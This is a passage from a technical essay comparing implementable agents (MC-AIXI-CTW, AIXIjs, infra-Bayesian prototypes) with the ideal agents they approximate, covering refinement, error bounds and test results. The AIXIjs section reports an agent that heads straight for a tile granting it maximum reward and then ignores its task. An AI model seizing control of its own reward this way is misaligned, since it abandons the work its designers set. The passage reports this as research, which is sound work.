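Banach and colleagues acknowledge that realisation has an advantage over retrenchment, since a developer can find out what happens to any property by substitution. They consider it a drawback that realisation requires both specifications to use the same language. Retrenchment can relate very different models, such as a continuous physical system and a digital controller, but tracking properties between them is much harder.

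### A margin that preserves the original guarantee

A developer can sometimes accept an error in the code without changing the safety guarantee. In *Approximating Idealised Real-Time Specifications Using Time Bands*, Dongol and Hayes (2011) do this for a pump that removes water from a mine. To prevent an explosion, the pump must be at a standstill whenever the methane is at or above a critical level C. An ideal controller checks the methane continuously and stops the pump instantly. A real one takes samples, and the pump needs time to slow down.

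A time band is a unit of time with a stated precision, such as the longest interval a sample may take. For each band, Dongol and Hayes assume a limit on how much the methane level can change within that interval. If the pump could stop instantly, lowering the controller's threshold from C by the limit for the sampling band would be enough. Because the pump takes time to stop, they lower the threshold by more than the limit for the sampling and pump bands combined. They then prove that the real controller meets the original safety condition, without weakening it.

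For example, let C be 1.5% methane, and suppose the level rises by at most 0.01 percentage points per second. If a sample takes up to 5 seconds and the pump takes up to 10 seconds to stop, the level can rise by 0.15 points in those 15 seconds. A threshold just below 1.35% is then safe.

The new controller refines only the safety condition, not the ideal controller, because at 1.4% methane the ideal one would pump water and the new one would not. The mine may hold more water as a result, and Dongol and Hayes leave to future work any proof that the controller makes progress. They also leave out errors in the sensors themselves. The safety proof depends on the assumed limit on the methane, so a sudden burst of gas could still be dangerous.

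The same method would work for an agent if someone could calculate how far its estimate of a danger might be from the ideal agent's. A planner can calculate this for a known computable environment by looking far enough ahead, but developers have no general way to calculate it for approximations of AIXI.

### Can retrenchment relate any two specifications?

Boiten and Derrick object that retrenchment holds between any pair of specifications if the WITHIN clause is strong enough. There is nothing to prove if WITHIN is never true, and almost nothing if CONCEDES is always true. They think retrenchment is valuable because it documents where and how a developer relaxed refinement. But they add that the clauses describe a specification's internal state, which makes them hard to relate to what a user would observe.

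Banach and colleagues accept the point about strong clauses, without naming Boiten and Derrick, and call these extreme cases trivial retrenchments. They reply that a developer who makes the clauses strong at least states explicitly how extreme the relationship is, and that a nontrivial retrenchment still requires a proof. They add that exact refinement can be pointless too, as when a system perfectly refines its specification by running two copies of it in lockstep.

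The reply successfully defends retrenchment as a form of documentation, but not the bare claim that a program "retrenches" AIXI. A program that always takes the same action also retrenches AIXI if its CONCEDES clause permits actions outside S(h), so the claim has content only once the developer states the clauses. Even then, someone has to estimate how often the concession will apply, as was done for the Mondex purse.

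Retrenchment also has no built-in measure of how close two systems are. Banach and colleagues note that the phrase "almost-refinement" suggests a nearness that their logical rule cannot express. Some newer program logics do include a numerical error bound. *Approximate Relational Reasoning for Higher-Order Probabilistic Programs* (Philipp Haselwarter and colleagues, 2025) presents a logic for proving that two randomised programs behave alike up to a stated error, with results checked in the Coq proof assistant. Both sides of the comparison must be programs, so neither can be the ideal itself, M or AIXI.

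## What existing implementations actually refine

The best-known program modelled on AIXI is MC-AIXI-CTW. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) presents it as the first computationally feasible approximation of AIXI. The program replaces both AIXI's mixture ξ and its search through possible futures. Its code comes close to meeting an exact specification, but a different one from AIXI's.

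### An exact mixture over suffix trees

The predictor works on one bit at a time and relies on counting. If a zeros and b ones have so far followed some context, the Krichevsky–Trofimov (KT) estimator gives a further 0 the probability

(a + 1/2) / (a + b + 1).

After three 0s and one 1, the estimated probability that the next bit is 0 is 3.5/5 = 0.7. If that bit is 0, the estimated probability that the one after it is also 0 rises to 4.5/6 = 0.75.

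The context is the last few bits of the history, and a prediction suffix tree determines how many of them matter. For example, a tree might use only the last bit when that bit is 1, but the last two when it is 0. Each leaf has its own counts. Since nobody knows the right tree in advance, an algorithm called context-tree weighting (CTW) averages over all trees up to depth D, giving each a weight of 2^(−Γ), where Γ is the tree's number of nodes, not counting leaves at depth D.

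There are 458,330 trees of depth 5 or less, and each further level roughly squares the number. CTW avoids listing them by computing, at every node n above depth D,

P(n) = ½ · KT(n) + ½ · P(n0) · P(n1).

KT(n) is the probability the estimator gives to all the bits seen in context n, and n0 and n1 are the two contexts one bit longer. The first term covers trees that stop at n, and the second covers trees that split there. At depth D, P(n) is KT(n).

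For example, let D be 1, and let the bits 1010 follow an initial 0. A tree that ignores the context has a single leaf with two 0s and two 1s, to which KT gives probability 3/128. A tree that splits on the context has one leaf for the bits that follow a 0, which are both 1s, and one for the bits that follow a 1, which are both 0s. Each leaf has probability 3/8, so the split tree has probability 18/128 and now holds six-sevenths of the weight. The probability that the next bit is a 1 is 1/7 × 1/2 + 6/7 × 5/6, or about 0.79. Laplace's rule never does better than a coin flip on this pattern.

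Veness and colleagues prove by induction on depth that the value at the root equals the weighted sum over all trees, so CTW computes its mixture exactly, in time proportional to D for each bit. For an agent, the program adds the bits of each action to the context without predicting them, and keeps a separate tree for each bit of the percept. Veness and colleagues call the resulting mixture Υ.

### Planning by simulation

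The planner estimates the total reward over the next m steps by simulating possible futures. Each simulation starts from the current history and moves through the part of the tree explored so far. Where the agent has to act, the planner picks the action with the highest value of

average return + C · √(log T / T_a),

where the average return is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, T is the number of visits to this point and T_a the number of times the planner has tried action a here. With C = √2 and 100 visits, an action tried 50 times gets a bonus of 0.43 and an action tried twice gets 2.15, so the planner keeps returning to neglected actions. It draws percepts from Υ. On reaching unexplored territory it adds a node, completes the m steps with random actions, and updates the averages along the path. When time runs out, the agent takes the action with the best average.

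The estimates converge to the true m-step values under the model as the number of simulations goes to infinity. Veness and colleagues give no bound for the 500 simulations per action they used while the agent was learning.

### Test results

"A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation" tests its agent on eight small problems and a version of Pacman. In Tiger, one door hides gold (a reward of 10) and the other a tiger (a penalty of 100). The agent can listen for the tiger, at a penalty of 1, and what it hears is correct 85% of the time. In Extended Tiger, the reward for gold is 30, and the agent can hear the tiger only while sitting but must stand up before opening a door.

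The table gives the average reward per cycle over 5,000 cycles, with random exploration switched off. The last column is for a simpler planner that uses the same model and number of simulations but compares only the possible first actions and assumes random behaviour afterwards.

| Problem | Cycles of experience | Simulations per action | Seconds per action | MC-AIXI-CTW | Simpler planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
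| 1d maze | 5,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Extended Tiger | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12.6 | 3.97 | −0.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 25,000 | 500 | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

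Veness and colleagues describe these scores as optimal or nearly so. In Kuhn poker, for instance, the best possible average is 1/18, or about 0.056. But a good score is weak evidence that a program meets a specification. The simpler planner isn't guaranteed to find the best m-step plan, even in the limit, yet it ties on three problems and comes close on three more.

In Pacman, the agent learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but it sometimes behaved erratically in long corridors with no food or ghosts in view. Each cycle takes 26 bits, so the agent's context of roughly 100 bits covered about four cycles. It also planned four cycles ahead.

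### Two stages between the code and AIXI

Let V_Υ(h) be the highest expected total reward over the next m steps under Υ, and V_Υ(ha) the highest once the agent has taken action a. The specification that the program approximates is

S_Υ(h) = { a : V_Υ(ha) = V_Υ(h) }.

Unlike AIXI's S, S_Υ is computable. The search covers finitely many futures, and every probability in Υ is a fraction, so a program can compare two values exactly and detect ties. An exhaustive planner would therefore refine S_Υ, and a developer could prove that it does. Such a planner would have to examine about a billion futures per action in the 1d maze, with three bits per cycle and a horizon of ten, and about 2 × 10^31 in Pacman.

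The actual program departs from S_Υ in up to three places:

| Part | Departure | What a proof would need |
|---|---|---|
| Context trees | rounding, if the arithmetic is not exact | a bound on the accumulated rounding error |
| Planner | a limited number of simulations | a bound on the chance of choosing a poor action after k simulations |
| Exploration | random actions during learning | a specification that limits how often they occur |

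The third departure is deliberate. The planner can't search far enough ahead to account for the benefit of most exploration, so Veness and colleagues make the agent sometimes act at random. In Pacman, the probability of a random action at cycle t was 0.9999 × 0.99999^t, which is still 37% after 100,000 cycles. A specification that only listed the allowed actions would have to allow all of them during this period.

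These gaps are hard to close for large problems, but each is an ordinary problem of numerical analysis or statistics. The second stage, from S_Υ to AIXI's S, is different because it replaces the class of hypotheses, and it cannot be a refinement. If every action in S_Υ(h) were also in S(h), the exhaustive planner would refine S, which the diagonal argument for AIXI rules out.

*Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010), a shorter paper on the same approach, claims that the approximation largely preserves AIXI's generality. But it can take far longer than M to learn a simple source. Suppose each bit repeats the bit 20 places earlier with probability 0.9, and the first 20 are coin flips. A short program describes this source, so M learns it quickly. A suffix tree must branch on the 19 bits in between before it reaches the one that matters, so it needs 2^20 leaves, about a million,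 each with its own counts. With D = 96, the tree has weight 2^(−2,097,151). The source is in the model class, but CTW needs millions of bits to learn it. As Veness and colleagues point out, Υ and ξ both favour simple hypotheses. But simplicity depends on the size of a tree in Υ and on the length of a program in ξ.

A developer could instead prove a result about how Υ performs in its actual environment, without reference to AIXI. Veness and colleagues do this for environments in which the next percept depends, by a fixed rule, on a limited number of recent cycles. If D is large enough, the expected total squared error of Υ's predictions grows only logarithmically, and for any fixed policy, the average squared error in Υ's estimate of the policy's value tends to 0.

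Veness and colleagues' argument that the agent's average reward approaches the optimum is weaker. It requires that the agent can recover from every mistake, and the theorem behind it covers only countable model classes, whereas the KT estimator averages over a continuum of models. They say the argument is not completely rigorous and suggest replacing each estimator with a fine grid of possible probabilities. The theorem's agent also plans to the end of its life, while theirs looked between 2 and 12 steps ahead during learning.

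### When the code departs from the theory

AIXIjs is an open-source collection of AIXI-like agents written in JavaScript. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) used it to compare agents whose long-run properties had been studied only in theory. In most experiments, an agent searched a 10 × 10 maze for a dispenser that gives a reward of 100 with probability 0.75. In the simpler of two models, the agent knew everything except the dispenser's location. It updated its beliefs by Bayes' rule and planned six steps ahead with 600 simulations of the kind MC-AIXI-CTW uses.

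One of the agents used Thompson sampling, which draws a single hypothesis from its current beliefs, acts for a while as if it were true, and then draws again. Leike proves that the value of this method converges to the optimum, whereas AIXI may stop exploring too early and never reach it. In the maze, however, Thompson sampling did worse than the Bayesian agent it was meant to improve on. Aslanides (2016) reports in *AIXIjs* that none of 50 runs found the dispenser in the first 50 steps.

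These results do not contradict the theorem, which concerns the long run and assumes that the agent acts optimally for each hypothesis it draws. The program can't do that because it plans only six steps ahead. With a discount of 0.99 per step, those steps carry only about 6% of the total weight of future rewards. In an open 10 × 10 grid, only 28 of the 100 tiles are within six moves of the starting corner, and walls can only make the routes longer. When the sampled hypothesis places the dispenser farther away than six moves, no plan the program considers reaches it, so the planner doesn't favor moving toward it. Aslanides and colleagues identify this as one cause of the poor results. The other is that the method makes the agent go to one tile at a time and wait there.

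The Bayesian agent also did worse when the dispenser always paid out than when it paid at random, although the first problem is easier. Aslanides and colleagues explain that the agent rules out hypotheses quickly when the dispenser always pays, so a short-sighted planner soon has few possible rewards within reach. A planner that searched all six-step futures perfectly would have the same difficulty. A fault in the intermediate specification can therefore make a program behave badly even if the program refines that specification exactly.

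Another experiment added a tile that changes the agent so that every later percept has the maximum reward. According to Aslanides, the agent searched normally for the dispenser until it was within six steps of this tile, then went straight to the tile and afterwards ignored everything else. A tester who had put the tile in a distant corner might never have seen this behaviour.

Aslanides found that the Bayesian agent earned less reward than two agents that seek only surprising percepts, and says he has no good hypothesis for why. The 2017 paper partly explains this result. A dispenser that gives reward at random is a lasting source of surprise, so agents that seek surprise stay near it. Aslanides also reports that the Bayesian agent earned less with a second model, in which it has to learn the layout too, whereas the 2017 paper reports that it performed significantly better with that model.

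### Agents that predict instead of planning

Catt and colleagues (2023) defined Self-AIXI, an agent that uses prediction for much of what AIXI does by search. It predicts its own future actions as well as its percepts, evaluates each available action on the assumption that its predicted behaviour will follow, and takes the best one. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mainly by Google DeepMind researchers, cites this work as showing that a predictor could in principle do most of what AIXI does.

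Self-AIXI is uncomputable when its predictor is a universal mixture, so it is another ideal and not a program. Replacing the mixture with a computable predictor would give an intermediate specification like S_Υ, and the second stage would remain. The code would be easier to check in one respect, because it would not need an m-step search.

A model-free agent learns what actions are worth without first building a model of its environment. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) applies this approach to universal agents. For such code, the intermediate specification would have to describe estimated values, because there would be no counterpart of Υ to check.

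### Networks trained on the output of universal machines

Grau-Moya and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks to imitate Solomonoff induction. They generated training data by running programs on universal machines, and the networks learned to predict the output. Genewein and colleagues say this method could in principle reach the universal limit.

This approach also has two stages. Anyone who generates such data has to stop each program at some point, so the samples come from a computable distribution, M_s, which leaves out whatever the programs would have printed later. The predictor with the lowest expected loss on these samples matches M_s, so M_s is the network's intermediate specification. M_s converges to M only in the limit, as the allowed length and running time grow, and the convergence has no computable modulus.

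Researchers can test the first stage on fresh samples. If a network's predictions are within 0.1 of M_s's on a million new histories, then with 95% confidence, the chance of a larger error on the next one is at most about three in a million. They need the correct predictions to do this, which may take a lot of computation for M_s. For data generated by random suffix trees, they can compute the correct predictions with CTW.

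Such a test is good evidence that the network is close to M_s on average, but it does not prove refinement, which concerns every history. A particular 50-bit program has about one chance in a billion of appearing among a million samples. The network could fail completely on that program's output without affecting its test results, whereas M's regret relative to the program is at most 50 bits. Testing every history is impossible, since a network that reads up to 256 bits has more than 2^256 possible inputs. Proving refinement would require deriving the network's behaviour from its weights, and a low training loss is not enough.

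### Approximating AIXI from below

Genewein and colleagues write that some algorithms approximate AIXI from below and are guaranteed to improve with more computation. They call these algorithms impractical, but take them to suggest that universal intelligence is a continuous score that in principle rises with more computation and data. They mean the Legg–Hutter score, which is an agent's average performance over all computable tasks, with simpler tasks weighted more. AIXI has the highest possible score by definition, so even a program that always takes the same action is "below" AIXI in this sense.

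The guarantee of improvement is more substantive, and an algorithm can provide it for a policy's value at the start under ξ. At stage k, a program considers every plan for the agent's first k steps, uses k steps of computation to find a lower bound on each plan's value, and keeps the plan with the highest bound so far. Under the recursive value, the highest bound never falls and converges to AIXI's value. The difficulty with M's predictions does not arise, because computing a value at the start does not require dividing by the probability of a history.

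Like the running totals for M, the bound need not rise smoothly, and it doesn't show how far it still is from the true value. It also gives little information about behaviour after rare histories, because it concerns only the start.

MC-AIXI-CTW, which Genewein and colleagues cite as a more sophisticated version of such algorithms, does not have this guarantee. Its choices approach S_Υ, not S, as the number of simulations grows. Making the context tree deeper does not turn Υ into ξ either. For the source that repeats bits from 20 places back, the correct tree has the same tiny weight at every maximum depth above 20.

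Genewein and colleagues also suggest that pretraining a large model on internet text is a resource-bounded approximation of universal compression that improves with scale. Here the intermediate specification is the distribution that produced the text. More training can bring a network closer to that distribution, but no theorem in their report bounds its distance from M. They call their arguments for this view incomplete and inconclusive, and leave open how far fine-tuned models and the software around them supply the planning AIXI requires.

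## Infra-Bayesian agents as targets

An infra-Bayesian agent chooses the policy with the best worst case over a credal set. Code that approximates such an agent can err in a direction that leaves its guarantees true, even when it chooses a different policy from the ideal agent.

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed the theory for agents whose hypotheses can't include the true environment. Kosoy explained on the podcast AXRP (2021) that an agent has to compute with all of its hypotheses, so each must be simpler than the agent, and a world that contains the agent is too complex to be one of them. A hypothesis that is a set of distributions can leave unspecified whatever the agent can't model. In a later AXRP interview, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy said that averaging over the set leads back to ordinary Bayesian reasoning, which offers guarantees only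 for environments that match something in the prior.

### A-measures and the update

An a-measure, short for affine measure, is a pair (λμ, b). Here μ is a probability distribution over histories, λ ≥ 0 is a scale factor and b ≥ 0 is an offset. It gives a reward function f the value

λ · E_μ[f] + b.

In the finite case, an infradistribution is a set of a-measures, and the lower expectation of f is the smallest value any member gives it. A credal set is the special case in which every λ is 1 and every b is 0. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) uses these definitions in the prototype described below.

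The offset is needed for learning. When an observation rules out some histories, the update removes them from μ but adds the reward the agent would have expected from them to b:

(λμ, b) → (λμL, b + λμ((1 − L)g)).

L is 1 on the histories that remain possible and 0 on the others, and g is the reward on each history.

For example, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball. If it is yellow, the agent wins 1. Otherwise the agent learns that it is not yellow, bets on red or black, and wins 1 if the bet is right. Before the draw, a plan to bet on red wins with probability at least 1/3, since there may be no yellow balls. A plan to bet on black wins whenever the ball is not red, so it wins with probability exactly 2/3. The agent therefore plans to bet on black.

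Now suppose the ball is not yellow, and the agent simply conditions each distribution on this fact. The probability of black is then somewhere between 0 and 2/3, and the probability of red between 1/3 and 1. The worst case for black is 0, so the agent abandons its plan and bets on red. The infra-Bayesian update prevents this by keeping the value of the yellow balls in the offset:

| The 60 other balls | Weight left on red | Weight left on black | Offset | Value of betting on red | Value of betting on black |
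|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all yellow | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| all black | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The worst case is 1/3 for red and 2/3 for black, as it was before the draw, so the agent keeps to its plan. The agent keeps to its plan in general because the updated value of a continuation equals the initial value of the whole plan that contains it. A final step rescales the values so that a constant reward of 0 is worth 0 and a constant reward of 1 is worth 1, which does not change the ranking of policies.

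Other update rules exist, and *Fixed Points and Envelope Dynamics on Credal Hyperspaces* (2025) argues that no single operation should be called "the" update of an imprecise model. A specification of an infra-Bayesian agent must therefore include the update rule as well as the set.

### Where the uncomputability comes from

Taking a worst case does not by itself make these agents uncomputable. If a credal set is a polytope, a convex set with finitely many corners, the smallest expected value always occurs at a corner. *Reversible Imprecise Markov Chains* (2025) notes that linear programming evaluates lower expectations efficiently on a finite state space. Updating adds no difficulty because the update is linear before rescaling and creates no new corners, as Aryal and colleagues point out. If the probabilities and rewards are fractions, a program can compare a finite list of policies exactly,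 as with S_Υ, and so refine the specification "choose a policy with the highest lower expectation".

The uncomputability comes from using a universal class of hypotheses. Suppose every hypothesis is a single lower semicomputable environment, weighted as in ξ. The resulting infradistribution has only one member, so taking the minimum has no effect and the agent is AIXI. The diagonal argument then applies.

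Dropping the weights and putting every computable environment into one credal set does not help. One of those environments never gives reward, so every policy's lower expectation is 0 and every policy is optimal. A program that always takes the same action would refine this specification, just as the idle garbage collector met its own.

As a remedy, Kosoy proposes a frugal universal prior, which would be broad enough for the real world but contain only hypotheses that an agent can learn and plan with in a reasonable time. Efficient methods exist for environments with few states, but a world of 20 objects with 10 states each has 10^20 states, so the prior has to exploit structure. Limiting the running time of the programs in Solomonoff's prior makes the agent computable but usually still far too slow. Bayesian inference with such a prior is NP-hard, partly because the data may come from a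 pseudorandom generator with an unknown seed. Kosoy long thought this ruled out a simple time-bounded version, but she has since reconsidered.

Her main approach is to replace general programs with a more restricted language for describing environments. In 2023 she listed three starting points:

- Compositional polytope-MDPs describe an environment as a combination of non-interacting parts and processes on different timescales. A program can find the optimal policy in time polynomial in the length of the description.
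- String machines build automata out of diagrams, and a designer can limit how much the diagrams express.
- Infra-Bayesian logic uses formulas to describe infradistributions. Technical difficulties have left the meaning of its higher-order version only partly defined, and the first-order version, which is complete, seems less natural for describing environments.

Kosoy thinks the answer may combine several of these. She also finds it plausible that transformers, the networks behind current language models, already learn with a prior of this kind, but nobody has a theory that would confirm it. The frugal universal prior is so far a list of requirements with some candidate parts, and developers cannot yet write a specification that uses it.

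### Errors that leave the guarantee true

Suppose a credal set C lies inside a larger set D. A minimum over D covers everything in C, so the lower expectation over D can't be higher than the one over C. If a program can compute with D but not with C, every lower bound it derives from D also holds for C.

Take an action that pays 1 unless a fault occurs, where the ideal agent's set contains every fault probability from 0.3 to 0.5. The worst case is 0.5, so the action guarantees an expected reward of 0.5. A developer who can't compute this range exactly might use a wider or a narrower one:

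| Range of fault probabilities | Guarantee | Is it true of the ideal set? |
|---|---|---|
| ideal, 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.5 | yes |
| outer, 0.25 to 0.6 | 0.4 | yes |
| inner, 0.35 to 0.45 | 0.55 | no, since a fault probability of 0.5 gives only 0.5 |

Suppose we add a safe action that always yields 0.45. The ideal agent takes the risky action, which it calculates will yield at least 0.5. An agent with the outer range can guarantee only 0.4 from the risky action, so it takes the safe one. The ideal agent's specification forbids that choice, so this agent does not refine the specification, although its guarantee of 0.45 holds. The inner range can cause the opposite problem. If the safe action yields 0.52, an agent with the inner range takes the risky action because it calculates a guarantee of 0.55, but the ideal set supports only 0.5.

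Suppose that under every policy, each distribution in the outer set D is within total variation distance δ of some distribution in C. Replacing C with D then lowers any policy's guarantee by at most δ, so the best guarantee under D is at most δ below the best ideal guarantee. The policy that looks best under D has an ideal guarantee at least as high as its guarantee under D. By choosing it, the agent therefore loses at most δ in ideal guarantee, half the earlier bound of 2δ for errors that can go either way. In the example, δ is 0.1 and the agent loses 0.05.

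Outer sets exist for Bayesian ideals too. The range of 0 to 0.875 computed earlier for one of M's predictions is an outer set around a single number. But an agent that maximises its worst case over such a range follows a different rule from AIXI's, whereas an infra-Bayesian agent with an outer set follows the same rule as its ideal, applied to a larger set.

Such an agent may still be far from the ideal. In a variant of Leike and Hutter's choice, action α always gives a reward of 1/2, and β gives a reward of 1 only if program n halts. A computable agent that has not yet seen the program halt keeps both possibilities in its set, so β's guarantee is 0. The agent takes α, whose guarantee holds either way, and misses half of the possible reward if the program does halt. If β instead gave 1 when program n runs forever, running the program would never raise β's guarantee, so the agent's guarantees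 would stay true but never converge to the ideal ones.

Before rescaling, the update treats each a-measure separately, so an outer set stays an outer set and its values remain lower bounds for the plan as a whole. The rescaled values can be too high. Suppose the agent can earn a reward only if a warning light comes on. The ideal set contains one distribution, in which the light comes on with probability 0.8 and a repair then succeeds half the time, so the rescaled value of the repair is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. An outer set adds a distribution in which the light comes on with probability 0.4 and the repair always succeeds. The worst case before rescaling is still 0.4, but the lowest probability of the light is now also 0.4, so the rescaled value doubles to 1. A developer who wants a guarantee should therefore report the unrescaled values.

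### Refinement in the opposite direction

Computer scientists use sets of distributions to define the meaning of programs that flip coins and leave some choices open. Each way of settling the open choices produces a distribution, and the program's meaning is the convex set of all these distributions. Settling a choice shrinks the set, so one program refines another when its set lies inside the other's. By this definition the ideal set C refines the outer set D, so the computable model is the specification and the ideal is its refinement, the reverse of the relation considered so far. For any fixed policy, a lower bound proved for D also holds for C by the usual rule for specifications, but the choice of policy does not carry over, as the safe action showed.

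Edalat, Di Gianantonio and Farjudian (2026), in *A Domain-Theoretic Foundation for Imprecise Probability and Credal Sets*, give the corresponding theory of limits. They order credal sets by reverse inclusion, so a smaller set counts as more information. On a compact metric space, every compact convex set of distributions is the intersection of polytopes that contain it. They prove that the map from a set to its range of probabilities for an event is Scott-continuous, so shrinking the set never widens the range, and the ranges along a shrinking chain of sets converge to the range of the limit.

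Such a chain resembles Boiten and Derrick's chains of specifications. It improves on them because a developer who compromises by picking one polytope gets guarantees that already hold for the limit. The theorem doesn't establish how fast the guarantees improve, and the developer still needs a program that produces the polytopes.

The order of events affects how large a set has to be. Suppose a program flips a fair coin, leaves a second bit open, and outputs 1 if the two match. If the second bit is settled before the flip, the chance of a match is exactly 1/2. If the bit can depend on the coin, the chance can be anything from 0 to 1. In the standard semantics, swapping two such steps can therefore change the program's meaning. *Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely* (Liell-Cock and Staton, 2026) presents a small language called IMP that avoids this by giving each source of uncertainty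 a name, which the compiler tracks. An imprecise coin flip in IMP is an ordinary flip whose probability is left open, and one compiled program supports both exact and interval calculations. A developer who doesn't know whether an environment can react to an agent's coin flips can use the larger set. In the example, this lowers the guaranteed chance of a match from 1/2 to 0, but the guarantee holds whether or not the environment can react.

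Safety engineers use similar approximations. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) describes shields that block unsafe actions by agents with unreliable sensors. The shield approximates the credal set of beliefs about the current state by a convex set with a finite description, then calculates the extreme values of linear functions over that set to determine whether to allow an action.

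### Learning which sets are true

An agent rarely knows the right credal set at the start. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) studies an agent that learns it over T rounds. In each round the agent picks an action, receives an observation, and calculates a reward between 0 and 1 by a known rule. A model M assigns each action a a convex set M(a) of distributions over observations. M is true if, whenever the agent takes action a, the environment draws the observation from a distribution in M(a). The environment may choose this distribution adversarially and in response to everything that has happened so far.

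The regret against M is T times the best worst-case reward per round that M guarantees, minus the agent's expected total reward in the least favourable environment for which M is true. In the fault example without the safe action, M guarantees 0.5 per round, so a regret of 500 after 10,000 rounds means an expected total of at least 4,500. Several models can be true at once, and an agent with low regret against all of them earns, on average, at least about as much as the most favourable true model guarantees.

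The learning algorithm has two parts. An estimator predicts the outcome of each action, and a decision rule randomises over actions so that the agent either gets high reward according to its current estimates or gains information that separates the remaining models. The estimator works like a betting market. Each model has a bettor that profits if the model is true and the market's odds differ greatly from the model's predictions. Another bettor profits when the odds predict more reward than the environment delivers. Because the algorithm sets the odds to keep the bettors' total wealth constant, no bettor can keep winning and the odds cannot stay wrong for long.

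The estimator is computable when there are finitely many models and observations. With 1,024 models and 99% confidence, the total squared error of its predictions, measured by Hellinger distance, is at most ln(2 × 1,024/0.01), or about 12, regardless of the number of rounds. Its total overestimate of the reward over T rounds is at most about 4.7√T, which averages to at most about 0.047 per round after 10,000 rounds and 0.0047 after a million.

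Appel and Kosoy use outer approximation inside their proofs. To handle an infinite class, they choose finitely many models so that every model in the class is within distance ε of one of them. They then enlarge each chosen model to include every distribution within ε of it. If some model in the class is true, the enlarged version of the chosen model near it is also true, so the estimator for finite classes applies.

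Another proof replaces each model with a simpler one that is true whenever the original is, and low regret on the simpler model implies low regret on the original. The simpler model has one recommended action in each state and a single linear constraint on what follows. In the fault example, the range from 0.3 to 0.5 can likewise be replaced with the single constraint "the fault probability is at most 0.5", which allows more probabilities but gives the same guarantee.

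The second proof concerns robust Markov decision processes, in which the environment picks the distribution over next states and rewards from a set. With S states, A actions and T episodes of H steps, the regret grows no faster than H√(S³AT), apart from logarithmic factors. The best earlier bound was H²(SAT²)^(1/3). The new bound assumes a limit on the total reward per episode, which the earlier one did not. Increasing T from 10,000 to a million multiplies the new bound by 10 and the earlier one by about 22.

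These theorems require that some model in the class be true. The sets M(a) also stay the same from round to round, so no action can permanently reduce what later rounds guarantee. Delegative reinforcement learning, one of the published safety theorems discussed later, covers settings where mistakes can be irreversible. Appel and Kosoy do not address computational efficiency, and they leave open whether a polynomial-time algorithm can match the √T rate.

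### A working prototype

Aryal and colleagues describe their program as the first proof-of-concept implementation of an infra-Bayesian reinforcement learner. It handles problems in which the state doesn't change, such as repeated choices between slot machines (bandits). The program stores an infradistribution as a finite list of corners. It can combine hypotheses in a weighted average, as a Bayesian would, or pool them without weights so that the worst one determines a policy's value. At each step it calculates the lower expectation of every policy on a finite grid, picks the policy with the highest, samples an action from it, and updates the corners.

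When each infradistribution has only one member, the program should behave like a Bayesian agent. In tests on four two-armed bandits with matched random seeds, the program and a Bayesian agent produced identical results.

Another test used two arms whose payout probabilities could change at every step, between 0.3 and 0.7 for arm 1 and between 0.4 and 0.8 for arm 2. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls arm 2, which guarantees an average payout of at least 0.4. It would do so even if arm 1 paid more for a long time, because an adversary could be using arm 1 as bait. Its worst-case regret was lower than that of the Bayesian agents it was compared with, but each of those agents was certain of one extreme combination of probabilities. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also choose arm 2.

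In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one holding $1. The opaque box holds $10 if a predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. With a 90% accurate predictor, taking one box earns $9 on average and taking both earns $2. The program took one box when the accuracy was above 55% and both when it was below, which is optimal. The agent's model included the payoffs, the predictor's accuracy and the prediction's dependence on the agent's policy. An agent maximising ordinary expected value over policies with the same model would make the same choices, so the result owes little to worst-case reasoning.

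The last experiment is the most informative. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent does not know which arm is better. In risky worlds, the better arm also has a small chance of a loss of 1,000. The Bayesian agents start with a probability of being in a risky world, while the infra-Bayesian agent assigns no such probability.

| Risky worlds | Agent | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
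|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 0.040 |
| 99% | Bayesian who expects 99% | 9.6 | 0.040 |
| 99% | Bayesian who expects 1% | 609.6 | 0.650 |
| 1% | infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0.000 |
| 1% | Bayesian who expects 1% | 0.4 | 0.015 |

In risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a Bayesian with the right prior and far better than one with a badly wrong prior. In mostly safe worlds, its median regret was 39.6, about 100 times the Bayesian's. The better arm yields 0.4 more per pull, so this regret corresponds to 99 pulls of the worse arm. The agent learned which arm yielded more and then avoided it, because in a risky world that arm is the trap.

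The prototype has no universal class of hypotheses. Its code could refine its own small specification exactly, apart from rounding and the grid of policies, but that doesn't show how to scale it up. Aryal and colleagues list continuous states, large hypothesis classes and decisions over several steps as future work, and note that their regret bounds still grow linearly with time.

### How much a true guarantee is worth

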